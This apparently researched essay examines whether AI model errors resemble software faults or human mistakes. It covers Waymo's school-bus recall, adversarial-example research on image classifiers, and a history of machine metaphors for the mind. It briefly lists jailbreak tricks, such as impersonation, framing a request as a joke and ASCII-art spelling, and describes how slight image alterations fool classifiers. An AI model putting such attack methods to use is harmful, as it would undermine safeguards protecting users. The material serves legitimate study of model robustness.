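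Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives an explanation close to the textbook account of a fault. The software already had features for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the features contained a dormant fault, and the new predictions activated it.

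The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph, then carried on. Waymo's engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common, identified the behaviour in October and changed the software so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. Every affected car had the update by 17 November. The report lists 12 citations and no collisions. It doesn't specify whether the new prediction method was a trained model or handwritten rules, and the recall procedure didn't require Waymo to treat the two differently.

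Waymo believed that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained of five violations after 5 November, when Waymo had told it that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that could not explain later cases. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, and two or three more violations followed, according to an official in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars, compared with a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles.

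One of the January cases had a different cause. The software deferred to a human when unsure, and the human was wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, is still looking into the case, but its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence of events. The car stopped for the bus and asked a human assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

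In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had been adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA is also keeping the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026), so outsiders can't compare the rates before and after the update. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). If so, the behaviour may have stopped or become rare, but only months after the update that was supposed to end it, and schools have been closed for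 part of the time since March.

The update may well have removed the cause that Waymo's engineers found, but a car can pass a school bus for several reasons, and correcting one fault leaves the others in place. The episode is a reason not to expect one update to end a failure. It isn't evidence against the software view, because ordinary software can also keep failing in the same way after one fault is fixed.

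People in Austin also judged the cars as they would judge drivers. A district official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Unlike a ticket, which affects one driver, an update changes thousands of cars at once. It can spread a fault as well as fix one, and the fault in this case had reached the whole fleet through an update.

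The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. In two later recalls, the company did restrict its cars while it worked on a remedy. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. In the other recall, NHTSA reported, Waymo restricted freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones. Both times, Waymo responded to a driving error by keeping its cars out of conditions they couldn't handle, as engineers would do with a weak component.

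### Errors without a specification

The school bus case suits the software view because Texas law states what a driver must do. Everyone could agree that the cars should have stayed where they were, and engineers could then look for what made them move. Flooded roads are a harder case because people could disagree about how deep the water has to be before a lane is "potentially untraversable", as Waymo's report puts it.

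Many of the tasks people give to language models are specified even less clearly. If a user asks for a summary of a long letter, many different summaries would be good, and nobody has written down which ones. The user may complain that the summary left out the third paragraph, while the developer thinks the omission was sensible. The main difficulty for the software view is that, without an agreed account of what a system should do, engineers don't know what fault to look for or when they have fixed it.

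Defenders of the view reply that many conventional programs also have no proper specification and few tests, and that the tests themselves can be wrong. No document lists the correct order for a page of search results. Lenders have used statistical credit scores since the 1950s, though they could not specify in advance which applicants would repay.

This reply is right about software, but accepting it means giving up the expectation that each model error has a fault behind it that someone could find and remove. When a weather program forecasts rain and the day turns out dry, its programmers don't usually search for a faulty line. They check how often its forecasts are wrong and whether a new version does better. If model errors are like these, engineers can still measure them, set thresholds and run regression tests.

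Engineers can also specify part of a task. An airline may be unable to define a good conversation, but it can require that its assistant never issue a ticket for a date the customer hasn't confirmed. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues give agents a list of constraints, such as not exposing personal data, and score them on how often they break one and how serious the consequences are. A minor violation counts 0.25 and a grave one counts 1, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent of its tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that commits a grave violation in 1 per cent. They keep this score out of their overall average because the average would hide rare catastrophes. A language model decides whether an agent has broken a constraint, so checking even this partial specification depends on a model that makes errors.

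## The view that model errors are a kind of their own

Many checks are designed around the errors that people make. Casinos rotate their dealers because long stretches at one task lead to mistakes, and hospital staff mark a patient's limb so that the surgeon operates on the right one. In a January 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, and Nathan Sanders argue that such checks will only partly work on AI systems, whose errors follow a different pattern. Other writers argue that programmers' habits will likewise mislead anyone who applies them to a trained model. If both arguments are right, people can't base their expectations of model errors on either human errors or software errors.

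### Against the comparison with people

Schneier and Sanders say that human errors tend to occur at the edge of someone's knowledge and to cluster there, so one calculus mistake probably means others. People make more errors when they are tired or distracted. They also tend to admit ignorance, so someone who is bad at calculus will often answer "I don't know". A manager can use these patterns to decide which of the Leeds travel agent's bookings to check: those for unfamiliar countries, those from the end of a long shift, and those she said she was unsure about.

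The essay claims that language models give no such help. Their errors seem to be spread randomly across subjects. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to say that cabbages eat goats, and it would sound equally confident in both cases. A manager checking the airline assistant's bookings could therefore do no better than pick some at random.

Schneier and Sanders suggest two responses. Developers could train models to make errors more like human ones, by penalising unintelligible mistakes more heavily than intelligible ones. They could also build checks that people would never tolerate undergoing themselves, such as asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers.

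They also concede that model and human errors overlap in several ways. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, but pollsters know that they can change people's answers too. Some models overlook facts in the middle of a long document, perhaps as a distracted reader would. People use some of the same tricks on each other that get a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else or saying that the request is a joke. Other tricks, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of typed characters, would not fool a person. People do sometimes make random and incomprehensible mistakes, but rarely, and often because something is seriously wrong. With these concessions, the claim becomes one about how often each kind of error occurs, which may have changed since the models of early 2025.

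### Against the comparison with software

Supporters of this view argue that software is the wrong category for a trained model, even though a model needs software to run. When wedding photographs turn out badly, people usually blame the photographer, and nobody expects to improve the pictures by rerunning the camera's software. Similarly, developers write the code that trains a model, but they don't choose the resulting weights or correct them by hand. Some supporters compare software's role in a model to that of chemistry in the human body. The body runs on chemical reactions, and a drug can sometimes help when it goes wrong, but chemistry does little to explain why someone caught the wrong train.

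Whether or not a model counts as software, the word matters less than the expectations that come with it. Supporters of the separate-kind view list five beliefs that they think hold for ordinary software and fail for models:

| Belief about ordinary software | What supporters say about a trained model |
|---|---|
| Mistakes in the code cause the faults | The cause usually lies in the training data, and in much of it at once, not in one bad document |
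| Careful reading of the code will reveal the cause | Nobody can read all the data or trace an error to a particular part of it |
| A corrected fault stays corrected | After retraining, the error may come back for a request that nobody tested |
| The same input gives the same output | An added question mark can change the answer, and developers usually add some randomness as well |
| Engineers can build what a specification describes | Developers don't know in advance all that a model will be able to do, and users discover some abilities months after release |

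Part of the argument is that training data is far larger than a program's code. The code of a large program might fill 50 megabytes, about as much as a small photo album. One public collection of training text has about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 85,000 years to read it.

The list makes ordinary software look tidier than it is. Its supporters admit that their statements about software don't hold for programs spread over many computers, code that does several things at once, or systems where programs and people's work interact in complicated ways. An airline's booking system has all three features. Two customers who request the last seat within the same millisecond might trigger a fault that is hard to track down. So the list describes quite well how a model differs from the faulty date routine, but much less well how it differs from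 the whole booking system.

### What the training data rewarded

The arguments so far are mostly about what model errors are not. Behind them is a positive account, in which the wrong ticket is a faulty generalisation from data. On this account, a model relies on whatever patterns improve its score in training, and errs where those patterns don't lead to what people wanted.

The best-studied test of this account involves adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a model fail. In a famous case, faint noise made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such failures, which many researchers had regarded as aberrations, come from real patterns in the data.

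Suppose a classifier must tell dogs from cats. Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let a feature f(x) be any number computed from the image x, adjusted so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that f(x) tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an adversary alters every image in the most damaging way allowed, where the limit might be a change of a few brightness levels per pixel.

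In an invented example, the shape of the ears might have an average of 0.6, which an adversary could reduce only to 0.5. A faint texture in the fur might have an average of 0.4, which the adversary could reduce to −0.3, so that it points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so the classifier will learn both features.

To find out whether such fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs slightly until a standard classifier put each one in a different, randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the photographs with those classes, so a clear picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier only on these photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing among the ten classes. In a harder version,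 they gave all the pictures of one class the same wrong label, so that learning from the visible shapes would lead to wrong answers. The new classifier still scored 43.7 per cent, which it could only have learned to do from the slight alterations.

The finding also helps explain why an image that fools one classifier often fools others trained separately, a fact that *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) calls otherwise curious. If the pattern is in the data, other classifiers will learn it too.

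Using the texture was not an error by the standard of the classifier's training. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well. People decided that faint textures shouldn't count, but ordinary training doesn't include that rule. The team does not claim that every adversarial example arises this way.

### Whether people see the same patterns

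Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often guess a classifier's wrong answers, which they shouldn't be able to do if classifiers rely on patterns that people can't see. In their first experiment, people looked at 48 abstract patterns that a classifier had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel, and chose which of two labels the machine had given. They were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the machine's answers seem strange partly because of the task. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, but a classifier has to choose a label from its list and has no way to express the difference.

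The agreement turned out to depend on which labels people were offered. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people who could choose from all 48 labels matched the machine only about 10 per cent of the time, though chance was 2 per cent. In a new experiment with four labels per image, people matched it 49.8 per cent of the time when the wrong labels were random. When the wrong labels also suited the image's obvious features, such as an orange curve that could be a volcano or a table lamp, the figure fell to 28.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. People seem to have guessed sensibly from colour and shape, but these features didn't single out one answer for them as they did for the machine.

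These patterns were plainly visible, but *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used much fainter alterations. People saw two versions of the same photograph, each altered towards a different class, and answered questions such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. With the smallest alterations, people chose the version altered towards the class in question 52 per cent of the time, while a neural network that had played no part in making the images did so 85.3 per cent of the time. The researchers attributed the human effect to a sensitivity, shared with the networks, to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. An effect two percentage points above chance is evidence that people pick up some of the same patterns, but it would be almost useless for predicting a machine's errors.

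### Where the question stands now

Researchers still disagree about why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the cause is networks storing more features than they have neurons. This makes the features overlap, and an attacker can combine many small overlaps to outweigh the right answer. In toy networks that stored 100 features in 20 units, more overlap made attacks more damaging, and training the networks to resist attacks reduced the overlap. In a full-sized image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of such training, and had to measure the overlap indirectly.

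Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, replicated the mislabelling experiment but also found attacks that the data don't explain. They trained four more classifiers the same way as the one under attack, but from different random weights. If an altered image also changed the output of these four, the attack had probably used a pattern in the data. If not, it had used a weakness specific to the classifier under attack. When attackers could change each pixel by at most 3 levels out of 255, about 40 per cent of successful attacks barely affected the other classifiers. At 8 levels, almost none did. So some adversarial examples are "features" and others are closer to bugs, although no programmer wrote them.

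Fragile patterns may also cause errors when nobody is attacking. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000 unaltered photographs to compare a standard classifier with one trained to resist attacks. On 2,140 of them, the standard classifier was wrong and the resistant one was right. Trimming 2 per cent from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from this list, but added roughly as many new ones. Some turnover was likely anyway, because many of the photographs a classifier gets wrong will be narrow misses. Even so, trimming changed which photographs were on the list without making these errors rarer, whereas a programmer expects a fix to reduce errors.

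Training image classifiers to resist attacks has not made them categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of resistant classifiers confidently disagreed, with one choosing "lion", for example, and the other "race car". They asked 60 people to choose between the same two labels. The classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, no better than chance. Because those images targeted these classifiers' weaknesses, a fairer comparison uses 17 other resistant classifiers that were not used to make the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The 17 classifiers agreed among themselves only 67.2 per cent of the time, so they had no common way of categorizing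 these images either.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate the size of the gap. A small colour image in their main experiments consists of 3,072 numbers. By one measure, real photographs of a given class, such as cats, vary in about 10 independent directions, whereas the images that a standard classifier confidently puts in that class vary in about 3,060. Most of those images look like random noise to people. Because they vary in so many directions, an attacker needs to change a picture of a dog only slightly to make the classifier label it "cat". For the classifiers most resistant to such attacks, the figure was about 250, still far above 10.

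This evidence comes from image classifiers and toy networks. Salvatore and colleagues think language models probably have a similar weakness, because gibberish strings can be used to attack them. That weakness wouldn't by itself show that a chatbot's everyday errors, like the wrong ticket, come from patterns people can't see.

### Claims that can be tested

The view that model errors are a separate kind leads to at least five claims that researchers can check:

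| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A model's errors don't cluster in particular subjects | Errors that bunch in the same subjects, or on the same questions, as people's errors |
| A model may get a request right once and wrong the next time, with nothing like fatigue to explain it | A model that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at a given request |
| A model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right | Lower confidence in the answers that turn out to be wrong |
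| Nobody can find the cause of an error and remove it for good | A correction that also holds for requests nobody tried during the repair |
| Models that learned from similar data make the same errors | Such models erring together no more often than chance would produce |

The claim that errors occur at random is hard to reconcile with the claim that they follow from the data, because errors determined by the data would have a pattern. Both claims could still be partly true if people can't see the pattern. The relabelled photographs looked like random mistakes to people, yet a classifier learned from them. Similarly, a language model's errors might look random to the airline's manager, while a second model trained on similar text could predict many of them.

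## How people have explained the mind through the machines of their time

Since at least the seventeenth century, people have explained the human mind by comparing it with machines, from fountains to computers. Each machine failed in its own ways, and people used some of these failures to explain what goes wrong in a mind. Comparing a machine's errors with a person's reverses this older habit.

Writers often reduce this history to a short list. The philosopher John Searle gave a famous one in 1984, which the IT History Society reproduces. He wrote that when he was a child, people always said the brain was a telephone switchboard. His list also included the neuroscientist Charles Sherrington, who thought the brain worked like a telegraph system, Freud, who often compared it to hydraulic and electromagnetic systems, and Leibniz, who compared it to a mill. Searle added that "I am told some of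 the ancient Greeks" thought it worked like a catapult. He believed that because people don't understand the brain very well, they compare it to the latest technology. By 2006 such lists were so familiar that a brain scientist in Richard Powers's novel *The Echo Maker* "knew the drill", in a passage included in Brad Pasanek's collection *The Mind is a Metaphor*. Only some of the entries match what people actually wrote.

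### Fountains and clocks

In his *Treatise on the Human Being*, René Descartes asked readers to imagine a machine that God had made to resemble a human body. A very fine part of the blood, which he called the animal spirits, flowed from the heart into cavities in the brain, then through the nerves into the muscles, changing their shape and so moving the limbs.

Descartes compared the nerves to the pipes of the fountains in the royal gardens, where water moved statues and even made them play instruments. The animal spirits, the fluid he thought flowed through the nerves, were the water, and the heart was its source. Objects that touched the senses were like visitors who unknowingly set the statues moving by stepping on certain flagstones. If visitors approached a statue of Diana bathing, it hid among the reeds, and if they followed it, a statue of Neptune threatened them with its trident.

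The fountains were useful as an explanation because a small push could release a large movement that someone had arranged in advance. The visitor's foot only released the water that moved Neptune. In Descartes's account, a touch on the skin similarly pulled a thread inside a nerve, which opened a pore in the brain and let the spirits flow to a muscle. This required no decision, but Descartes left room for decisions by comparing the rational soul to the keeper of the fountains, who could start, stop or redirect the water.

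In the *Sixth Meditation* (1641), Descartes used a cord to explain how the body, seen as a machine, goes wrong. Pulling a cord in the middle moves its far end just as pulling the near end does. The nerves from the foot run through the calf, thigh, back and neck to the brain, so a disturbance anywhere along the route can produce a pain that seems to be in the foot. This would explain why amputees he had heard of felt pain in a limb they no longer had.

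Descartes saw a similar problem in dropsy, a disease in which fluid collects in the body, because patients could feel thirsty when drinking would make them worse. He thought that a given motion in the brain could produce only one sensation, and that the best sensation was the one that was usually right. He therefore considered it better for a dry throat to mislead a few people with dropsy than everyone in good health. More than three centuries later, James Reason explained habit intrusions similarly, as responses that suit most cases but go wrong in an unusual one.

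Descartes also pointed out that a badly made clock obeys the laws of nature just as exactly as an accurate one. People call it wrong only because they compare it with a better clock. The same is true of a language model that gives a false date. Descartes thought a sick person was different, because a thirst that harms the person who feels it is an error in itself.

Descartes used hydraulics to explain misplaced pains and harmful thirsts, but not false beliefs. He blamed a childhood habit of jumping to conclusions for the belief that a star is no bigger than a candle flame, and he held that the mind alone could know the truth about such things.

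The fountains Descartes described were not those of Louis XIV, although Daniel Graham says they were in *An Internet in Your Head* (2021) and describes the waterworks at Versailles. Descartes wrote the treatise between 1629 and 1633, according to the Cambridge edition of *The World and Treatise on Man*, and Louis was born in 1638. Descartes held the work back after the Inquisition condemned Galileo, and it was published only after his death.

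The theory did not last long. The biologist Matthew Cobb (2021) recounts in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* that when experimenters cut nerves, no fluid came out. In the 1670s Jan Swammerdam, a pioneer of the microscope, suggested that something might travel down a nerve like a vibration down a plank, but he couldn't explain how.

### Whether the hydraulic model lasted 1,600 years

The psychologist Robert Epstein dates the hydraulic model much earlier, to the invention of hydraulic engineering in the third century BCE. He says the invention made it popular to explain the mind by the flow of bodily fluids called humours, and that this metaphor persisted for more than 1,600 years, handicapping medicine all the while. His 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, excerpted in History News Network's *The brain is not a computer*, takes its list of metaphors from a 2015 book by George Zarkadakis.

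The humours were blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. Doctors blamed illness on an imbalance among them, which they tried to correct, often by draining blood. They also linked each humour to a temperament, and thought too much black bile made a person melancholic.

The dates don't fit Epstein's account of how the doctrine began. *The historical context of the computer metaphor of the brain* (Natasha Abrahams, 2018) credits it to Hippocrates and gives his dates as 460 to 370 BC. Epstein says the doctrine was inspired by engineering invented in a century that began about 70 years after Hippocrates died.

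"More than 1,600 years" is true of the humours, and if anything too low. A span of 1,600 years starting in the third century BCE would end in the fourteenth or fifteenth century, and humoral medicine lasted longer than that. Salon's *Blood and bile and phlegm, oh my!* (2007), which discusses a history of the humours by Noga Arikha, says that it dominated for 2,000 years.

It is much less clear that the humours were ever a comparison with a machine, and modern writers disagree about which machine it would have been. Abrahams likens the humours to the flow in a water clock. Josef Parvizi, in *Specialization of Functions in the Human Brain*, thinks doctors had water channels and aqueducts in mind. Cobb, interviewed in David Eagleman's podcast episode *Why has the brain always been our hardest puzzle?* (2025), says many ancient Greeks explained the mind by *pneuma*, a kind of air or wind, and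 connects this with the wind that drove their ships.

Ancient doctors may not have reasoned from machines, as Descartes said he did. The closest evidence is a claim Abrahams takes from Zarkadakis, that the physician Galen thought people were hydraulic automata, but she doesn't quote Galen. People could also see that the body contains fluids when it bled, so they didn't need to get that idea from engineering.

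A theory about bodily fluids lasted for more than 1,600 years, but the comparison with hydraulic machinery is hard to document before Descartes and faced serious challenges within decades of his death. Yet Epstein places Descartes in the stage after the hydraulic one, with automata driven by springs and gears.

### Leibniz's mill

Searle's entry on Leibniz gets the argument backwards. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz began the *Monadology* in 1714, and in section 17 he asked readers to imagine a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until they could walk into it as into a mill. Inside, they would find only parts pushing on one another, "and never anything by which to explain a perception". He concluded that perception belongs to something simple, without parts.

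The mill mattered because a visitor can inspect everything in it. Leibniz used it to argue that no mechanism could explain perception, so he was rejecting the kind of comparison that Searle credits him with. Stewart Duncan notes in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* that philosophers still disagree about how the argument works. Some think it depends on perception being inexplicable in mechanical terms, and others think it depends on the unity of a mind. Searle's mistake is partly understandable, because Leibniz did call souls "incorporeal automata" in the next section, but he meant that they were the sources of their own actions, not that they had mechanical parts.

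Leibniz therefore thought that a mind could become confused but could not fail by breaking a part. He wrote that a person who has many small perceptions, none of which stands out, is dazed, like someone giddy from spinning round. He also thought that people rely on habit in three-quarters of what they do, expecting whatever followed last time, as a dog runs from a stick that once hurt it.

### The telegraph

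The electric telegraph, developed in the late 1830s, offered a better comparison than water because its messages arrived almost at once and could make something happen far away. Cobb reports that in 1850 the inventor Alfred Smee took the likeness literally, writing that whatever an animal sees, feels or hears "is telegraphed to the brain". People also made the reverse comparison, calling the telegraph the nervous system of the country.

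The German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz drew a more precise comparison between nerves and telegraph wires in 1863. A telegraph wire can ring a bell, explode a mine or move a magnet, depending on the apparatus at its end. Helmholtz argued that nerves likewise all carry the same kind of signal, and that sights differ from sounds because the brain interprets the signals differently. A person can therefore misperceive something even when every nerve is working normally. Pressing on a closed eye, for example, can make someone see light, because the brain treats any signal from the optic nerve as light.

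Helmholtz had already used the language of messages to describe how inattention slows people's reactions. In 1850 he gave people a weak electric shock and asked them to move a hand or their teeth as soon as they felt it. The average reaction took between 0.12 and 0.20 seconds. He estimated that the brain needed about a tenth of a second to perceive the shock and will the movement, and that the rest was the time signals took to travel along the nerves. Reactions took much longer when the person was thinking of something else, which in telegraphic terms is a delay by the clerk rather than a fault on the line.

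According to Abrahams, people also used the telegraph to explain mental breakdown, which they attributed to a failure to transmit messages. But the comparison did not explain how a mind could recover or improve. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal compared a single nerve cell to telegraph equipment, but objected in 1894 that a grid of telegraph wires was rigid, whereas well-directed mental exercise could improve the brain.

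### Freud's quantities

Sigmund Freud began his *Project for a Scientific Psychology* in September 1895. He wanted to make psychology a natural science by describing mental processes as a quantity that moved through the neurons and obeyed the general laws of motion. He got the idea from patients with hysteria and obsessions, who had what he called excessively intense ideas.

Freud proposed that neurons tend to get rid of this quantity by passing it on, and eventually discharge it through the muscles. People can run away from a bright light but not from hunger, so the system has to store enough quantity for them to go and find food. Barriers where neurons meet make this storage possible. Whenever quantity gets through a barrier, the barrier becomes easier to cross, and Freud thought memory consisted of these easier paths.

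It is hard to say which machine Freud had in mind. Searle says he compared the brain to hydraulic and electromagnetic systems, while the psychologist Gary Marcus, in a 2015 newspaper article that Pasanek also collects, says he compared it to a steam engine. Freud names no machine when he sets out his principles at the start of the *Project*, but his description of neurons that fill and empty is closer to Searle's version. Steam appears in summaries of his later theory. For example, *Using Metaphors to Understand the Brain*, a set of course slides from UC San Diego, likens repressed desires to steam pressure that will cause an explosion unless it finds a safe outlet. Freud planned a fourth part of the *Project* about repression but seems never to have finished it.

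Freud's *Project* does explain hallucination, as a flow in the wrong direction. A very painful experience leaves an unusually easy path for quantity to follow. When the person remembers the experience, quantity can flow back along this path to the neurons that serve perception, and the person then perceives the memory as if it were happening again. In time the ego, a group of neurons that holds a steady store of quantity, "tames" the memory by binding the quantity in place.

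Near the end of the manuscript, Freud asks "What is error?", and most of his answers have little to do with flow. People make mistaken judgements when they treat two things as the same and neglect a difference that matters. This is bound to happen sometimes, because the world is too complicated to take in whole. They make errors of ignorance when their senses can't reach something, and errors of inattention when they are distracted. They can also err by following only the lines of thought that suit their purposes, or by leaving some unexplored. Reason's doctor who mistook meningitis for flu would fit into this list.

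Freud also used his mechanism to explain errors of logic. He thought biological rules govern where attention should go during thinking and when thinking should stop, and that breaking these rules causes displeasure, which is why a contradiction feels unpleasant. If someone followed all the rules and still got a bad result, they could use a leisurely "critical thought" to go back over the whole train of thought and find the error.

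By late November, Freud was writing that he no longer understood the state of mind in which he had "concocted" this psychology. Twenty years later he concluded that every attempt to picture ideas as stored in nerve cells, and excitations as travelling along nerve fibres, had failed completely.

### Switchboards and a loom

A telephone exchange could connect any caller to any other, which a telegraph line could not do. In a passage that Cobb quotes, the French philosopher Henri Bergson called the brain "a kind of central telephonic exchange" whose job was to put communications through or delay them. *The Science of Life*, a popular work by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, compared nerve cells to clerks and their fibres to telephone wires. The book also used the older comparison with the telegraph. It explained that when something touches a hair, the impulse is like a rap on a door,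 identical to the impulse in any other nerve, and a "central government" has to interpret it. These examples make Searle's memory of his childhood believable.

A telephone exchange might fail because a wire broke or too many people rang at once. A caller might also reach the wrong number, but in an early exchange that was usually the fault of the operator, who connected the calls by hand. Descartes' fountains likewise had a keeper, and the wires in *The Science of Life* had a government. These comparisons could explain a lost message as a fault in the machinery, but they attributed a wrong decision to another person inside, whose error still needed explaining.

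Sherrington's best-known comparison is of the brain to a loom, rather than to the telegraph that Searle mentions. In *Man on His Nature* (1940), he imagined the brain waking from sleep. Sparks spread across its almost dark surface, and it becomes "an enchanted loom where millions of flashing shuttles weave a dissolving pattern", as quoted in the Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Questions on a big idea*. The pattern always means something but never stays the same. This comparison describes how a working brain might look, but it includes no part that could jam or leak, so it doesn't help explain errors.

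The loom also suggests that people don't always choose the latest technology. Surf Wiki's *Enchanted loom* identifies it as a Jacquard loom, a machine for weaving complex patterns that dates from 1801. If so, it was nearly 140 years old when Sherrington wrote about it. He used more than one device as an analogy. Graham says he also described neurons as valves, so he may well have used the telegraph too.

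### The digital computer

With computers, the borrowing went in both directions. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a paper that treated nerve cells as units of logic. A nerve cell either fires or doesn't, just as a statement is either true or false. A cell that receives signals from two others works as an "and" if it fires only when both are active, and as an "or" if one is enough. Connecting many such cells can produce complicated chains of logic.

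Two years later, the mathematician John von Neumann drew on this paper when he proposed a design for an electronic computer. Cobb told Eagleman that von Neumann presented the design to the US government as a computer that would be like the brain. Cobb thinks nervous systems don't really work as McCulloch and Pitts supposed, but the design worked very well for computers, and people were soon saying the brain was like a computer. Epstein writes that von Neumann "stated flatly" in a 1958 book that the nervous system is "prima facie digital", but "prima facie" means "at first sight", so the statement was more cautious than Epstein suggests.

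Comparing the mind to a computer suggested that an error could come from either a defective part or the program. To see how a defective part could cause an error, suppose that a cell makes someone pull a hand away only when a stove is hot and the hand is touching it. If the cell's threshold fell from two signals to one, the "and" would become an "or", and the person would flinch at a hot stove across the room. But if thoughts are software, as people began to say, a person could also follow a bad rule while every cell worked perfectly. That is hard to imagine when the mind is compared to a fountain.

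The comparison between brains and computers doesn't fit all kinds of damage. Cobb said that if someone removed the microphone from his computer, it would not rewire itself to use the camera instead. But some people regain speech after a stroke, sometimes because the other side of the brain has taken over. Cobb added that remarkable recoveries are rare.

Abrahams objects that the computer metaphor leaves no room for learning. That is true of a computer that only follows fixed instructions, but by the mid-1980s researchers including Geoffrey Hinton were using computers to run small neural networks, the ancestors of today's language models. Some of these networks learned the past tenses of English verbs from examples and, according to Cobb, made mistakes like those children make. Even after learning that the past tense of "go" is "went", they would produce "goed".

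This was a new explanation of error. A blocked pipe or a broken wire stops a machine from doing its job, whereas "goed" comes from the same process that correctly produces "walked" and "jumped". The network had learned the most common pattern and applied it too widely. Francis Crick, who had turned to neuroscience after helping to discover the structure of DNA, was impressed by the networks but doubted that they were good models of the brain, because they learned by sending signals backwards through their connections, which he argued real neurons don't do.

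### The words that people kept

Many of these devices have disappeared from daily life, but English speakers still use them to describe minds in trouble:

| Phrase | Device it brings to mind | What has gone wrong | What it suggests doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting off steam | Steam engine | Pressure has built up | Release it safely |
| Crossed wires | Telegraph or telephone | Messages have become mixed up | Start the conversation again |
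| Overloaded | Electrical circuit or telephone exchange | Too much has arrived at once | Reduce the demands |
| On autopilot | Aircraft | A routine is running without attention | Look up and check |
| Hard-wired | Electronic circuit | The tendency is built in | Put up with it |
| Needing a reboot | Computer | The mind is stuck in a bad state | Stop, rest and start again |

Most of these phrases are about strong feelings, exhaustion or breakdown. Only "on autopilot" would suit the travel agent from Leeds who typed the day before the month, because no pressure had built up in her and she wasn't overloaded. Each phrase also suggests a remedy, which may be bad if the comparison is wrong. Abrahams worries about "hard-wired" for this reason. She argues that newspapers use it to describe differences between men and women, and that it makes those differences sound impossible to change.

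Historians disagree about how much harm such comparisons do. Cobb thinks that metaphors can limit scientists' imagination, but sees no sign that the "wiring diagram" has done so, since every biologist knows that neurons aren't wires. The computer scientist John Daugman was more worried. He warned in his essay *Brain Metaphor and Brain Theory* that a metaphor that seems liberating at first can end up imprisoning thought.

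Historians also group the devices differently. Douwe Draaisma's *Metaphors of Memory* is mainly about devices that store things, such as wax tablets, photographs and phonograph records. These fail most obviously when the record fades or is damaged, which resembles forgetting more than any fault in a fountain does. Abrahams, citing Draaisma, writes that the telegraph and the telephone both led people to see the brain as a "central office" in charge of the body. Cobb instead stresses the difference between the two, because a telephone exchange, unlike a telegraph line, can reroute messages.

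### Language models

Eagleman predicted in August 2025 that language models would be the next addition to the list. He said young scientists who grow up with them will think of the brain as a giant network that can pay attention to certain words, whether or not that is correct. Cobb replied that Eagleman might be right, but said he wanted "a bit more meat on it". Eagleman agreed that it might take some years.

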